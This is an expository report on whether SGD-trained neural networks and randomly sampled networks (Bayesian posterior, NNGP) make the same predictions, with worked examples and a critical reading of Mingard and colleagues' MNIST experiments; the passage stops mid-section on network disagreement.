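# Do trained and randomly sampled neural networks make the same predictions, and what would that show about learning?

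## Two ways to choose a network, and three meanings of agreement

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A classification network takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat" or "ship". To set the weights, a developer gathers examples with known labels, the training set S, and runs a procedure that adjusts the weights until the network's labels match the known ones. The developer mainly wants the network to label inputs outside S correctly, so they keep a second collection of labelled examples, the test set E, out of training and use it only to count mistakes. A network generalises if it makes few mistakes on E.

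The usual way to train a network is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It starts from random weights, calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the error on a small batch of training examples, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats with the next batch. Many modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have far more weights than training examples. SGD can usually train such a network to classify every training example correctly, which is called interpolating the training set.

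Interpolation alone does not guarantee accurate predictions on new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training photographs fall into ten classes. Without data augmentation or a penalty on large weights, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. When they replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same design again, it still reached 100% on the training set but scored only 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing gives with ten classes.

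A network can also fit the correct training labels perfectly and still predict poorly on new data. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) used plain SGD to train ResNet18, a standard network, on the true CIFAR-10 labels from two kinds of starting point. Training accuracy reached 100% both times, but test accuracy was 84.8% from ordinary random weights and 56.0% from weights first trained to fit random labels.

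*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) considers a two-class task with 100 test images. There are 2^100 ways to label those images, roughly 10^30, and an overparameterised network can fit the training set while producing any of them. More than half of these labellings contain between 47 and 53 mistakes. Only about 10^-23 percent contain three or fewer, yet trained networks mostly produce one of these.

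Classical learning theory does not explain why. It guarantees a small gap between training and test error when the set of functions a method can return is limited enough, but for large networks its bounds are too loose to be informative. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, still treat this as an open puzzle, though they point out that the networks' success contradicts no theorem, because a method can succeed without a guarantee. Many functions fit the training data, so something other than fit must determine which one the method returns.

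One candidate is the training procedure. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, call this the prevailing view. On this view, SGD has an implicit bias, meaning that the way it searches makes it favour some interpolating networks over others. The standard example is linear regression, where Zhang and colleagues showed that SGD finds the solution with the smallest weights. The other candidate is the architecture. The count above is of labellings, but SGD searches over weights. If a few good labellings each correspond to an enormous range of weight settings and the many bad ones to almost none, then nearly any search that finds a fit would find a good one. The obvious way to separate the two candidates is to find networks that fit the data without using SGD and see whether they still generalize.

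### Random sampling and SGD as probability distributions

To compare what each method finds, Mingard and colleagues define a function, for a given S and E, as the list of labels that a network assigns to all the inputs in both sets. Networks that fit S all assign the same labels to it, so their functions can differ only on E. With two classes and 100 test images, each of these functions can be written as a string of 100 zeros and ones. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) named the mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Many weight settings produce the same function.

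Now fix a distribution over weights, for instance an independent Gaussian (bell curve) for each one. Draw weights from it without looking at any data, and the network computes some function f. Write P(f) for the probability of getting f in this way. Random sampling adds a single step, which is to throw away every draw that misclassifies a training example. The probability that a surviving draw computes f is the posterior probability, and Bayes' rule gives it:

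P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) × P(f) / P(S)

Here P(S|f) is 1 if f labels every training example correctly and 0 otherwise. P(S) is the sum of P(f) over all functions that fit the training set, which is the probability that one random draw fits. For a function that fits, the formula therefore reduces to P(f)/P(S). Conditioning on the training set rules out the functions that don't fit and divides the probabilities of the rest by the same number, so their relative probabilities don't change. If f was a thousand times as probable as g before any data arrived, and both fit, f is still a thousand times as probable. Any preference that random sampling shows among fitting functions was already present in the architecture and the weight distribution.

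Someone could carry out this procedure literally, by drawing networks until one fits. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that the network found by this "guess and check" method is a single draw from the posterior. In their version, a network fits when its training loss falls below a threshold. Guess and check needs 1/P(S) draws on average, and Pakman and colleagues judge it unfeasible beyond very small training sets and two classes, so most comparisons approximate P_B.

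The corresponding quantity for SGD is the optimiser probability, P_SGD(f|S). It is the share of training runs that end at the function f, when each run starts from random weights and trains on S until the first full pass that leaves no training errors. Intuitively, it measures how large a region of starting weights leads to f. Mingard and colleagues estimated it from between ten thousand and a million trained networks per experiment, and discarded any run that never reached a perfect fit.

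Under this definition, the starting weights need not follow the same distribution as the weights in random sampling. The rule for when to stop training also matters. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), for example, runs SGD for 60 passes even if it has already fitted the data, and only then discards the networks with training errors.

Valle Pérez and colleagues needed a link between the two probabilities for their theoretical bounds on test error, so they informally assumed that SGD samples close to uniformly from the weights that fit the training data. If SGD sampled exactly uniformly from those weights, and random sampling also drew weights uniformly, P_SGD and P_B would be equal, but their definitions do not guarantee this.

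### A classifier with a single weight

An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a classifier has one weight, an angle from 0 to 360 degrees that sets a direction in the plane. It labels a point positive if the point lies within 90 degrees of that direction, and negative otherwise. The training set has two positive points, at 0 and 90 degrees. The classifier labels both positive only if its weight is between 0 and 90 degrees, so a quarter of the possible weights fit the training set.

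The first of the two test points, A, is at 330 degrees and changes from positive to negative as the weight passes 60 degrees. The second, B, is at 350 degrees and does the same as the weight passes 80 degrees. These two changes divide the fitting arc into three parts, each corresponding to a different function on the test points. No fitting weight makes A positive and B negative, so the architecture rules out the fourth labelling.

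| Weight (degrees) | Label of A | Label of B | Random sampling | Turn to the nearer edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 | positive | positive | 2/3 (0.67) | 0.54 |
| 60 to 80 | negative | positive | 2/9 (0.22) | 0.06 |
| 80 to 90 | negative | negative | 1/9 (0.11) | 0.40 |

When the angle is sampled uniformly, the probability of landing in an arc is the arc's size in degrees divided by 360. For the function in the top row, P(f) is 60/360 and P(S) is 90/360, so P(f)/P(S) is 2/3.

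The last column shows the results for a simple learner that also starts from a uniform random angle. It keeps that angle if it already fits, and otherwise turns it towards the nearer edge of the fitting arc and stops there. The 270 degrees of non-fitting starts split evenly, with 135 turning to the edge at 0 degrees and 135 to the edge at 90. The top function gets 60 + 135 = 195 of the 360 degrees, or 0.54, and the bottom function gets 10 + 135 = 145, or 0.40. The middle function touches neither edge, so it gets only the 20 degrees of starts already inside it, or 0.06.

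Both methods use the same architecture, training set and distribution of angles, and both always interpolate. But the learner returns the bottom function nearly four times as often as random sampling does, which is a small example of implicit bias.

Real training can also resemble a learner that moves only as far as it must. When Liu and colleagues started plain SGD from weights that had learned random labels, ResNet18 moved a relative distance of about 0.2 before it fitted the true labels, compared with about 0.95 from an ordinary random start. Training for longer can produce yet another bias. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that gradient descent on linearly separable data, if it continues indefinitely, converges to the boundary with the widest margin. In the example, a weight of 45 degrees gives that boundary, so the top function would have probability 1.

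So if P_SGD and P_B turn out to be close for real networks, that is an empirical finding about those networks and training settings.

### What "agreement" can mean

The weakest claim is that SGD and random sampling have equal average accuracy. Pakman and colleagues make this kind of comparison by estimating the most common test accuracy among interpolating weights and comparing it with the accuracy that SGD reaches. The volume hypothesis is that weights that generalise well fill far more of the fitting region than weights that generalise badly. This is also a claim about accuracy, and it doesn't specify which test examples a network gets wrong.

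How often two equally accurate classifiers agree depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose two classifiers for a two-class task are each 90% accurate. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on 100% of the examples. If their mistakes never overlap, they disagree on the 20% of examples that one of them gets wrong and agree on the other 80%. If their mistakes are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An observed agreement of 82% is therefore no more than we would expect by chance at this accuracy.

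Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed correcting for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected from independent errors and divides by the most that could remain:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For the two 90% classifiers, kappa rises from about −0.11 at 80% agreement, through 0 at 82%, to 1 at 100%. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain that when two classifiers are equally accurate, kappa is the share of responses that one classifier would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed agreement. They also found that estimates of kappa are noisy, with a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide in their simulations even with 400 test examples.

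Similar accuracy with different predictions does occur in practice. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) compares deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an expensive method for sampling weights from a posterior. The ensembles generalised well, but the probabilities that they assigned to labels were distinct from those of the sampler. (That posterior need not use the all-or-nothing likelihood defined above, so the result does not settle how P_B and P_SGD compare.)

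Perfect agreement would be the wrong standard, because even two networks trained by SGD don't agree perfectly. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports that two training runs of the same architecture disagree on new images at about the same rate as each one makes errors. For two-class networks with 90% accuracy, that would mean 90% agreement and a kappa of about 0.44. Random sampling is no more consistent in the angle example, where two independent draws from the posterior label the test set identically only 41 times in 81.

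It therefore makes more sense to compare methods than single networks. One measure is the per-example error rate, the share of a method's networks that misclassify a given test example. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that 21,736 of 60,000 trained networks classified one CIFAR-10 image correctly, which puts SGD's error rate on that image at 63.8%. If random sampling had the same error rate as SGD on every image, each image would be equally hard for both methods.

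Even then, they could differ in how often they return each function. Suppose two methods each misclassify test example A in 10% of their networks and test example B in 10%. The first method's errors on A and B are independent, so it gets both right with probability 0.81 and both wrong with probability 0.01. The second method always gets both right or both wrong, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Their per-example error rates are identical, but the second method returns the function with two mistakes ten times as often.

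Function probabilities capture this difference. If two methods have identical function probabilities, they also have identical per-example error rates, and therefore identical average accuracy. Neither implication holds in reverse. Function probabilities are also the hardest quantity to measure, because estimating P_SGD(f|S) by counting requires the same complete labelling to appear many times. Mingard and colleagues kept their test sets to 50 or 100 examples largely for this reason, and reported that P_SGD and P_B correlate strongly across the functions they found.

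A correlation is weaker than equality. The two probability columns of the angle example have a correlation of 0.58, or 0.25 after taking logarithms, despite the large surplus on the bottom function. Three functions are far too few to make either figure reliable, but the gap between them is a reason to check which scale and which functions were used for any reported correlation. Even if the probabilities were equal, that would describe only what the methods return, not how they produce it. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that produce the same sorted list by different steps.

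## Counting which functions each method finds

Counting works only if the same labelling recurs, so the first attempt to measure P_SGD(f|S) used a very small problem. In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one binary output. The inputs have only 2^7 = 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones. There are 2^128 such strings, about 3.4 × 10^38, and the network can produce almost all of them.

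The researchers picked one of these functions as the target. Each training set contained the target's values on 118 of the 128 inputs, leaving the network to predict the other ten. For each training set, they estimated how often each method returned each function. They then averaged the results across training sets so that the comparison wouldn't depend on one particular split.

The researchers had to use substitutes for both random sampling and plain SGD. Plain SGD did not fit all the training labels, so they used two variants. One, which they called adversarial SGD, tracks how often the network has recently misclassified each training example and puts the ones it misclassified most into its batches more often. The other was Adam, a popular variant that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

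The researchers used the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) to estimate P(f) and P(S), and so P_B(f|S), without sampling random weights. When a network has random weights, its outputs on any fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution as its layers become infinitely wide. The NNGP is this limit.

Valle Pérez and colleagues reported close agreement between the two sets of averages, with some scatter. They called this promising evidence but said the question still needed much more work. The agreement was close when they set the standard deviation of the random weights to 10, but much worse when they set it to 1. They separately found that the weights of SGD-trained networks had a variance about ten times smaller than the values used in their main calculations. They took this as a possible sign that SGD adds some bias of its own towards good solutions.

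Averaging over training sets also produces some agreement by itself. A method that always fits the training set can return only functions that match the target on all 118 revealed inputs. The target always qualifies. A function that differs from it on one input qualifies only when that input is among the ten hidden ones, which is true of 10/128, or 7.8%, of the possible training sets. A function that differs on two inputs qualifies for about 0.55% of them. Any two methods that always fit would therefore tend to give the target a high average and more distant functions a low one, even if they had nothing else in common.

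Mingard and colleagues later returned to the same small network and avoided both the averaging and the approximation. For each of seven target functions, they fixed one training set of 32 inputs, drew 10^10 random weight settings, and kept those that fitted the training set. The SGD probabilities correlated with the ones from these draws and had a similar order of magnitude, but were not equal. With the usual classification loss, SGD raised the probability of the most likely functions by about a factor of two. Mingard and colleagues describe this as small compared with the whole range of probabilities, but add that it can significantly change the average error because the most likely function dominates the results. The test covers only targets that the architecture already favours, meaning those that random weights produce fairly often, because too few draws would have fitted the others.

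### Extending the comparison to images and text

Guess and check is not feasible with 10,000 training images. For larger tasks, Mingard and colleagues therefore trained many networks, usually between 10,000 and 1,000,000 per setting, and counted how often they found each function. They used the NNGP to estimate how often random sampling would find the same functions. They turned every task into a choice between two classes and kept the test sets small.

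| Data | The two classes | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | even; odd | 10,000 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | T-shirts, coats, pullovers, shirts, bags; trousers, dresses, sandals, trainers, ankle boots | 10,000 | 100 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | positive; negative | 45,000 | 50 |
| Ionosphere (34 measurements per example) | structure in the ionosphere; none | 301 | 50 |

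Their basic network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and was fully connected, meaning that every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. For Fashion-MNIST they also used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. For the film reviews they used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which reads a text in order and carries information forward from earlier words. They made the layers wide because the NNGP is exact only for infinitely wide layers.

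Their estimate of P_B depended on the loss, the quantity that training reduces. With squared-error loss, the two labels become the numbers −1 and +1, and the loss is the squared distance between the network's output and the right number. The NNGP then has an exact formula for the distribution of outputs on the test images, given the training data. They drew from that distribution, assigned one label to positive outputs and the other label to the rest, and counted functions just as they had for SGD. This differs slightly from the definition of P_B, because the formula requires training outputs close to −1 or +1, with a standard deviation of about 0.045, while the definition requires only that every training label be right.

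No exact formula for P(f)/P(S) exists with cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. The paper instead used a standard approximation called expectation propagation, but only for functions that the optimiser had already found. This comparison can show that SGD returns functions with a low P_B, but it cannot directly reveal a function that random sampling often returns and SGD never does. The approximate probabilities were also multiplied by a constant to make them sum to about one, which was 3.59 for the MNIST network but about 115,000 for the LSTM. The cross-entropy results are therefore better evidence about the relative probabilities of functions than about their absolute probabilities.

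### The main result on handwritten digits

The main experiment used the fully connected network on MNIST with squared-error loss. Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks with SGD and drew a million functions from the NNGP. The same few tens of functions, out of 2^100 possible, accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods.

The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the NNGP draws. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the NNGP.

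A scatter plot with logarithmic axes compares the two methods. Each point is one function. Its horizontal position is the share of SGD runs that returned it, its vertical position is the share of NNGP draws that did, and its colour is the number of test images it gets wrong. A diagonal line marks equal probabilities. Most of the high-probability functions lie near this line, and their two probabilities typically differ by less than a factor of ten. That would include a function that SGD returned in 5% of runs and the NNGP in 1% of draws, which is a large difference by everyday measures but small compared with the full range of P_B, hundreds of orders of magnitude by the paper's estimate.

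If a function appears in only one of the samples, the paper plots it on an axis, at its frequency in that sample. The paper does the same with functions that appear fewer than ten times, because such small counts are unreliable (a count of ten has a standard error of about three). These functions still count towards the average errors.

With a million samples, the cutoff of ten corresponds to a probability of 10^-5. The average probability of a function that fits the training set is 2^-100, or about 10^-30, because 2^100 functions share a total probability of one. Every function in the body of the plot is therefore at least 25 orders of magnitude more probable than average. Both methods return the same few functions out of so many, which is still informative. But the correlation in the plot covers at most the top five orders of magnitude, from 10^-5 to 1. We can't tell from it whether a function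 with a P_B of 10^-12 is also more likely under SGD than one with a P_B of 10^-20.

The two methods differ in how often they produced functions outside the 913 they have in common. About 23,000 of the million SGD runs ended at functions that never appeared among the NNGP draws, while only about 400 of the million NNGP draws gave functions that SGD never found. Two samples of equal size from the same distribution would, on average, leave equal shares unmatched, so SGD spread its runs over more functions than the NNGP did. SGD also made about 17% more mistakes, a gap far too large to be sampling noise with a million samples on each side.

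To look below the cutoff, the authors constructed functions by taking the correct labels for the 100 test images and flipping a chosen number of them at random. They did this 20 times at each error level, from no mistakes to 100, and estimated each function's P_B by expectation propagation. The average logarithm of P_B fell almost linearly with the number of mistakes, so each extra mistake divided the probability by a roughly constant factor.

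This factor has to be large for accurate functions to dominate. There are 100 labellings with exactly one mistake, 4,950 with two and 161,700 with three. If a typical two-mistake labelling were only ten times less probable than a typical one-mistake labelling, outcomes with two mistakes would still be about five times as common as outcomes with one. The estimated P_B fell steeply enough to outweigh this growth in the number of labellings. The estimates are rough, though. The probabilities of all functions should add up to one, but the estimated averages imply a total of about 0.1. P_SGD could not be measured for these rare functions, so the claim that it falls in the same way is only a conjecture.

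The more accurate functions also tended to be simpler. Complexity was measured by the share of test images that lie close to an input with the opposite label, and functions with a low share had both a higher P_B and fewer mistakes. We would expect this from simplicity bias if the true even-or-odd rule for digits is itself fairly simple.

### Other data and other networks

A fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST with Adam and cross-entropy loss had an average error of 2.11%, and a plain convolutional network trained the same way had an average error of 2.25%. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value from each small patch, lowered the convolutional network's error to 1.96%. P_B and the optimiser probability correlated strongly for all three networks.

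Adding max-pooling raised the probability of the most common one-mistake function under both methods. This is useful evidence because a correlation measured on a single network can't show whether the two probabilities respond to a new architecture in the same way. However, max-pooling is only one modification, and it changed the average error by just 0.29 percentage points.

The closest match came from the same max-pooling network with squared-error loss. Over 99% of the SGD runs and over 99% of the NNGP draws gave the same function, with average errors of 2.01% for SGD and 2.00% for the NNGP. Nearly every network must have misclassified the same two images out of 100. But when one function has almost all the probability, there is little else to compare, especially with only 2,000 SGD runs.

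The overlap was smaller outside images. For the film reviews, the authors trained the LSTM 2,200 times with squared-error loss and Adadelta, another SGD variant, and drew 26,000 functions from the NNGP. They had removed the most common words from the reviews so that some functions would appear often enough to count. The average errors were close, at 5.22% for training and 5.04% for the NNGP. Functions found by both methods accounted for 77.0% of the training runs but only 54.1% of the NNGP draws. With so few runs, many moderately rare functions would be missing from one sample or the other even if the two distributions were identical, so these figures are consistent with either close agreement or a substantial difference.

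On the ionosphere data, the mismatch ran in the opposite direction from MNIST. Functions found by both methods made up 99.8% of the Adam runs but only 43.1% of the NNGP draws. The other NNGP draws gave many functions that Adam never found at that level of sampling. The authors still call the correlation here "fairly good". Adam was also more accurate, with an average error of 4.59% compared with 5.41% for the NNGP.

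### How the amount of training data matters

Mingard and colleagues also varied the size of the MNIST training set from 1,000 to 20,000 examples and kept the test set at 100 images. As the training set grew, the most common functions became more probable by several orders of magnitude under both methods, fewer functions were needed to make up 90% of the runs, and the correlation became considerably tighter. The average errors also fell:

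| Training examples | Adam, cross-entropy | Adagrad, squared error | NNGP, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.65% | 2.68% | 5.29% |
| 5,000 | 3.33% | 1.24% | 1.98% |
| 10,000 | 2.20% | 1.14% | 1.61% |
| 20,000 | 0.89% | | |

Some of the tightening is probably due to sampling noise. With little training data, the runs spread over many functions, so each function appears only a few times and its estimated frequency is noisy. More data concentrates the same number of runs on fewer functions, which reduces the noise. Even if the two distributions were identical, the plot would therefore look more scattered at 1,000 examples than at 20,000.

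Counting noise can't explain the gap in average error. With 1,000 examples, networks trained with Adagrad, another variant of SGD, made about half as many mistakes as the NNGP with the same loss. Only about 40% of the Adagrad runs found a function that also appeared among the NNGP draws. With 10,000 examples, Adagrad still made about 30% fewer mistakes. On this task, then, the methods agree much more closely at the standard setting of 10,000 examples than at 1,000.

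The paper attributes the trend to the strength of the preference in P_B. More training data concentrates P_B on a few functions, and the optimiser is expected to follow P_B more closely when the functions' probabilities differ very widely. Randomising 20% of the training labels also weakened the correlation, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Batch size, learning rate and optimiser

P_B does not depend on the training procedure, so when the loss, architecture and training set are fixed, any change in the optimiser probability must come from that procedure. Mingard and colleagues call such changes second-order effects and measured several on MNIST.

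With Adam and cross-entropy loss, the average error rose with batch size, the number of training examples that the optimiser uses for each step. It was 1.13% for batches of 32, 2.20% for batches of 128 and 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, reduced the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%, about the same as for batches of 128.

The function probabilities explain this recovery. At the original learning rate, the probabilities for batches of 128 and 512 correlated more tightly overall, even though the average errors differed. With the higher rate, the match improved for the most common functions and worsened for the rare ones. The common functions largely determine the average error, so the two settings ended up with similar accuracy. Comparing only the correlations across all functions would have wrongly suggested that the accuracies were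 closer at the original rate.

Larger batches can reduce error. With squared-error loss, increasing the batch size from 32 to 128 lowered the average error from 1.88% to 1.22%, because training converged more often on a few accurate functions that already had a high P_B.

The choice of optimiser had effects of a similar size. The experiments compared four variants of SGD with cross-entropy loss and batches of 128. Training either stopped at the first pass without training errors, as usual, or continued for 64 further passes with no errors, which the paper calls overtraining.

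| Optimiser | Average error, usual stopping rule | Average error, overtrained |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2.20% | 1.73% |
| Adagrad | 2.63% | 2.19% |
| Adadelta | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| RMSprop | 1.02% | 1.01% |

Adam and Adagrad gave very similar function probabilities, and so did Adadelta and RMSprop, but the two pairs differed noticeably. Adam with batches of 32 closely matched RMSprop with batches of 128, so the grouping depends on batch size as well as the optimiser. Overtraining had a milder effect than switching optimiser. It slightly raised the probability of the most accurate function and reduced the scatter around the NNGP prediction, so stopping at the first error-free pass may be too early for some networks to have reached the pattern that P_B predicts.

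All eight settings in the table share the same P_B, yet the highest average error is 2.6 times the lowest. This is compatible with a strong correlation on logarithmic axes, where doubling a function's probability moves its point by only 0.3 of a unit. But doubling the probability of one of the few functions that dominate the results can noticeably change the average error.

The correlation held across a wide range of settings. In another set of experiments, the authors used 200 test images, batches of 32 to 512, and learning rates from a hundredth of the default to eight times it. The optimiser probability remained roughly proportional to P_B in each case they show. So these choices redistribute probability among functions that P_B already favours, and the authors found no ordinary setting that sent most runs to functions with a very low P_B.

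### The authors' conclusion and the limits they acknowledge

Mingard and colleagues explained how they would interpret their results before reporting them. If P_SGD and P_B differed significantly, SGD would be an important source of the preference for functions that generalise. If they were broadly similar across many settings, the preference would come mainly from P(f), the distribution over functions before any training. They concluded that the preference is "to first order, determined by the parameter-function map of an untrained DNN" (deep neural network), and that SGD is not its primary source.

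They limit this claim to the question of why overparameterised networks generalise at all. Guessing on a two-class task gives 50% error, and every optimiser they tried on MNIST with 10,000 training examples achieved an error below 3%. The NNGP reached 1.61% without any gradient descent, so gradient descent is not necessary for this level of accuracy on this task. They treat improving a network that already generalises as a separate question, and agree that the optimiser and its settings matter there. In practice, reducing the error from 2.63% to 1.02% can be a substantial improvement.

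The paper also acknowledges that most of its experiments used one fixed training set and one fixed test set. As a check that the result did not depend on one choice of images, it reports results for a second, randomly chosen set of 100 MNIST images. The average error with Adam was 1.62%, compared with 2.20% on the original test set, and the overall correlation looked much the same, although its slope changed slightly. The paper suggests that future work average over training sets, as the 2018 Boolean test did.

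Larger test sets quickly become impractical. If a network's mistakes on different images are close to independent, which the paper found to be roughly true on MNIST, doubling the test set squares the probability of a typical function. A function that SGD returns once in 1,000 runs on 100 images would correspond to one that it returns about once in a million runs on 200 similar images. The paper estimates that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed, so a study that needed a million runs would then need about 10^12.

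The same constraint favours easy tasks. When networks make many mistakes, those mistakes can occur in many combinations, so few functions recur often enough to count. All four tasks had two classes, and most of the experiments used images on which the networks were wrong only 1% to 3% of the time. The authors therefore recommend studying systems with higher error rates, where they say the optimiser's own bias may be larger.

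## How much correlation shared accuracy and shared hard examples produce

On MNIST, SGD and the NNGP mostly returned the same functions, with probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. Part of this match follows from accuracy alone. Two methods that are usually right will often return functions with few mistakes and rarely return functions with many, even if they work in completely different ways. The baselines below, calculated for this report, show how much correlation this produces. Some of them use published error rates.

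### Methods that share only their accuracy

Suppose a method misclassifies each of 100 test images independently with probability 2%. A particular function with k mistakes then has probability 0.02^k × 0.98^(100−k). Each extra mistake replaces a factor of 0.98 with 0.02, which divides the probability by 49. The table also shows this calculation for the average error rates of SGD (1.88%) and the NNGP (1.61%) in the main MNIST experiment.

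| Mistakes | Number of such functions | Probability of each at 2% error | At 1.88% (SGD's average) | At 1.61% (the NNGP's average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.133 | 0.150 | 0.197 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0027 | 0.0029 | 0.0032 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 0.000055 | 0.000055 | 0.000053 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 0.0000011 | 0.0000011 | 0.00000086 |

The last two columns describe imaginary methods that share only their average error with SGD and the NNGP. Their probabilities fall together over five orders of magnitude and never differ by more than a third. So for functions with up to three mistakes, shared accuracy alone would bring the two probabilities well within a factor of ten of each other.

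The correlation would be perfect even if the two methods had quite different accuracies. Under this model, each mistake lowers the logarithm of a function's probability by a fixed amount, so plotting one method's log probabilities against the other's gives an exact straight line whenever both error rates are below 50%. Methods with 1% and 10% error, for example, would have a log correlation of 1, although the line's slope would not be 1.

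A difference in accuracy can also make agreement look poor. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the MNIST training labels and tested on 50 images, SGD's average error was 13.4% and the NNGP's was 5.80%. Functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the NNGP draws but 24.3% of the SGD runs. If every image were equally hard, SGD would be about 67 times less likely than the NNGP to label all 50 correctly at those error rates. Some of the mismatch therefore reflects how many mistakes SGD made rather than which images it got wrong.

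But in the main MNIST result, the networks must have made most of their mistakes on a few images. If every image were equally hard, with a 2% error rate, it would take nearly two million functions to make up 90% of the probability. For SGD and the NNGP, it took only a few tens, and they were the same functions. The mistake-free function would also be 49 times as probable as any function with one mistake, but the most probable function had one mistake.

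### When some images are harder than others

Let p_i be a method's error rate on image i, and keep the assumption that mistakes on different images are independent. The probability of a function is then a product with one factor for each image, which is p_i if the function gets the image wrong and 1 − p_i if it gets it right. Taking logarithms gives

log P(f) = log P(f₀) − Σ log((1 − p_i)/p_i)

where f₀ is the function with no mistakes and the sum runs over the images that f gets wrong. A mistake on an image with a 2% error rate divides the probability by 49, as before. A mistake on an image with a 40% error rate divides it by only 1.5, and above 50% a mistake makes the function more probable.

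To see what shared hard examples add, suppose three methods each average 2% error on 100 images. Method A gets four hard images wrong 40% of the time and each of the other 96 wrong about 0.4% of the time. Method B has the same error rates on the same images. Method C also has four hard images and the same error rates, but its hard images are different from A's.

| Function | Method A | Method B | Method C |
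|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| One mistake, on an image that is hard for A and B | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.00036 |
| One mistake, on an image that is hard for C | 0.00036 | 0.00036 | 0.058 |
| One mistake, on any other image | 0.00036 | 0.00036 | 0.00036 |

The same one-mistake functions are common under methods A and B, and the common ones are about 159 times as probable as the rest. Shared accuracy could not produce this pattern, because it affects all one-mistake functions equally. The correlation between A's and C's log probabilities for the 100 one-mistake functions is −0.04.

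Across all 2^100 functions, however, the log probabilities of A and C have a correlation of 0.96. The number of mistakes varies so much across them that it hides the difference in which images are hard for A and C. A high correlation over a wide range of probabilities is therefore weak evidence that two methods make the same mistakes.

Overlap among the most common functions is better evidence. The 16 functions whose mistakes all fall on A's hard images account for 67% of A's probability but only 9% of C's. In the MNIST experiment, the functions that both methods produced accounted for nearly all the SGD runs and NNGP draws. Because so few functions dominated, the images that were hard for SGD must largely have been hard for the NNGP too.

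### Measured error rates on single images

Mingard and colleagues measured these rates for the same 100 MNIST images, using ten million NNGP draws and a million SGD runs. The rates varied by many orders of magnitude under both methods, and a few images caused most of the errors. In a separate check with 50 test images, they attributed the higher average error to one hard image.

They also tested whether the mistakes were independent by multiplying the single-image rates to predict each function's probability, then comparing the prediction with how often the function appeared. The two were close for both SGD and the NNGP, at least for functions that appeared often enough to count. If the mistakes are independent, a function that misclassifies one image can be the most probable only when more than half of the networks misclassify that image. That image would then account for over 30% of the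 NNGP's errors.

If multiplying 100 error rates nearly reproduces the function probabilities, then the 913 functions that both methods found are not 913 separate pieces of evidence. Any two methods with independent mistakes and similar error rates on the few hard images would produce much the same scatter plot. The paper includes a small plot of the two methods' error rates on each image, describes the correlation as fairly tight for the highest rates, and says that this helps to explain the correlation between function probabilities.

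Independence also explains why the average logarithm of P_B fell almost linearly as the researchers flipped more test labels at random. Each randomly chosen mistake lowers the logarithm by the same amount on average, whatever the individual error rates. An accurate method with independent mistakes would also produce a falling straight line, so the line adds no separate evidence about how SGD behaves.

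Networks trained on colour photographs show a similar pattern. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. Only 36.2% of the networks got the hard image from the first section right, and 60.7% got a second image right. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Across the test set, only five pairs of images departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

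Jordan also checked how much overall accuracy varied between runs. If errors were independent, the standard deviation would be 0.145 percentage points, and the measured value was 0.149. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their high scores on the first half were mostly luck.

These results are for networks trained for 64 passes through the data. After four passes, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 expected under independence, because some runs were better than others across the whole test set. The independence assumption also failed for test data that differed from the training data and for some unstable language models, so it needs to be checked for each experiment, especially when training stops early.

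### How often two trained networks disagree

Repeated training runs provide another measure of how concentrated the mistakes are. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that two SGD runs disagree with each other about as often as each one makes errors.

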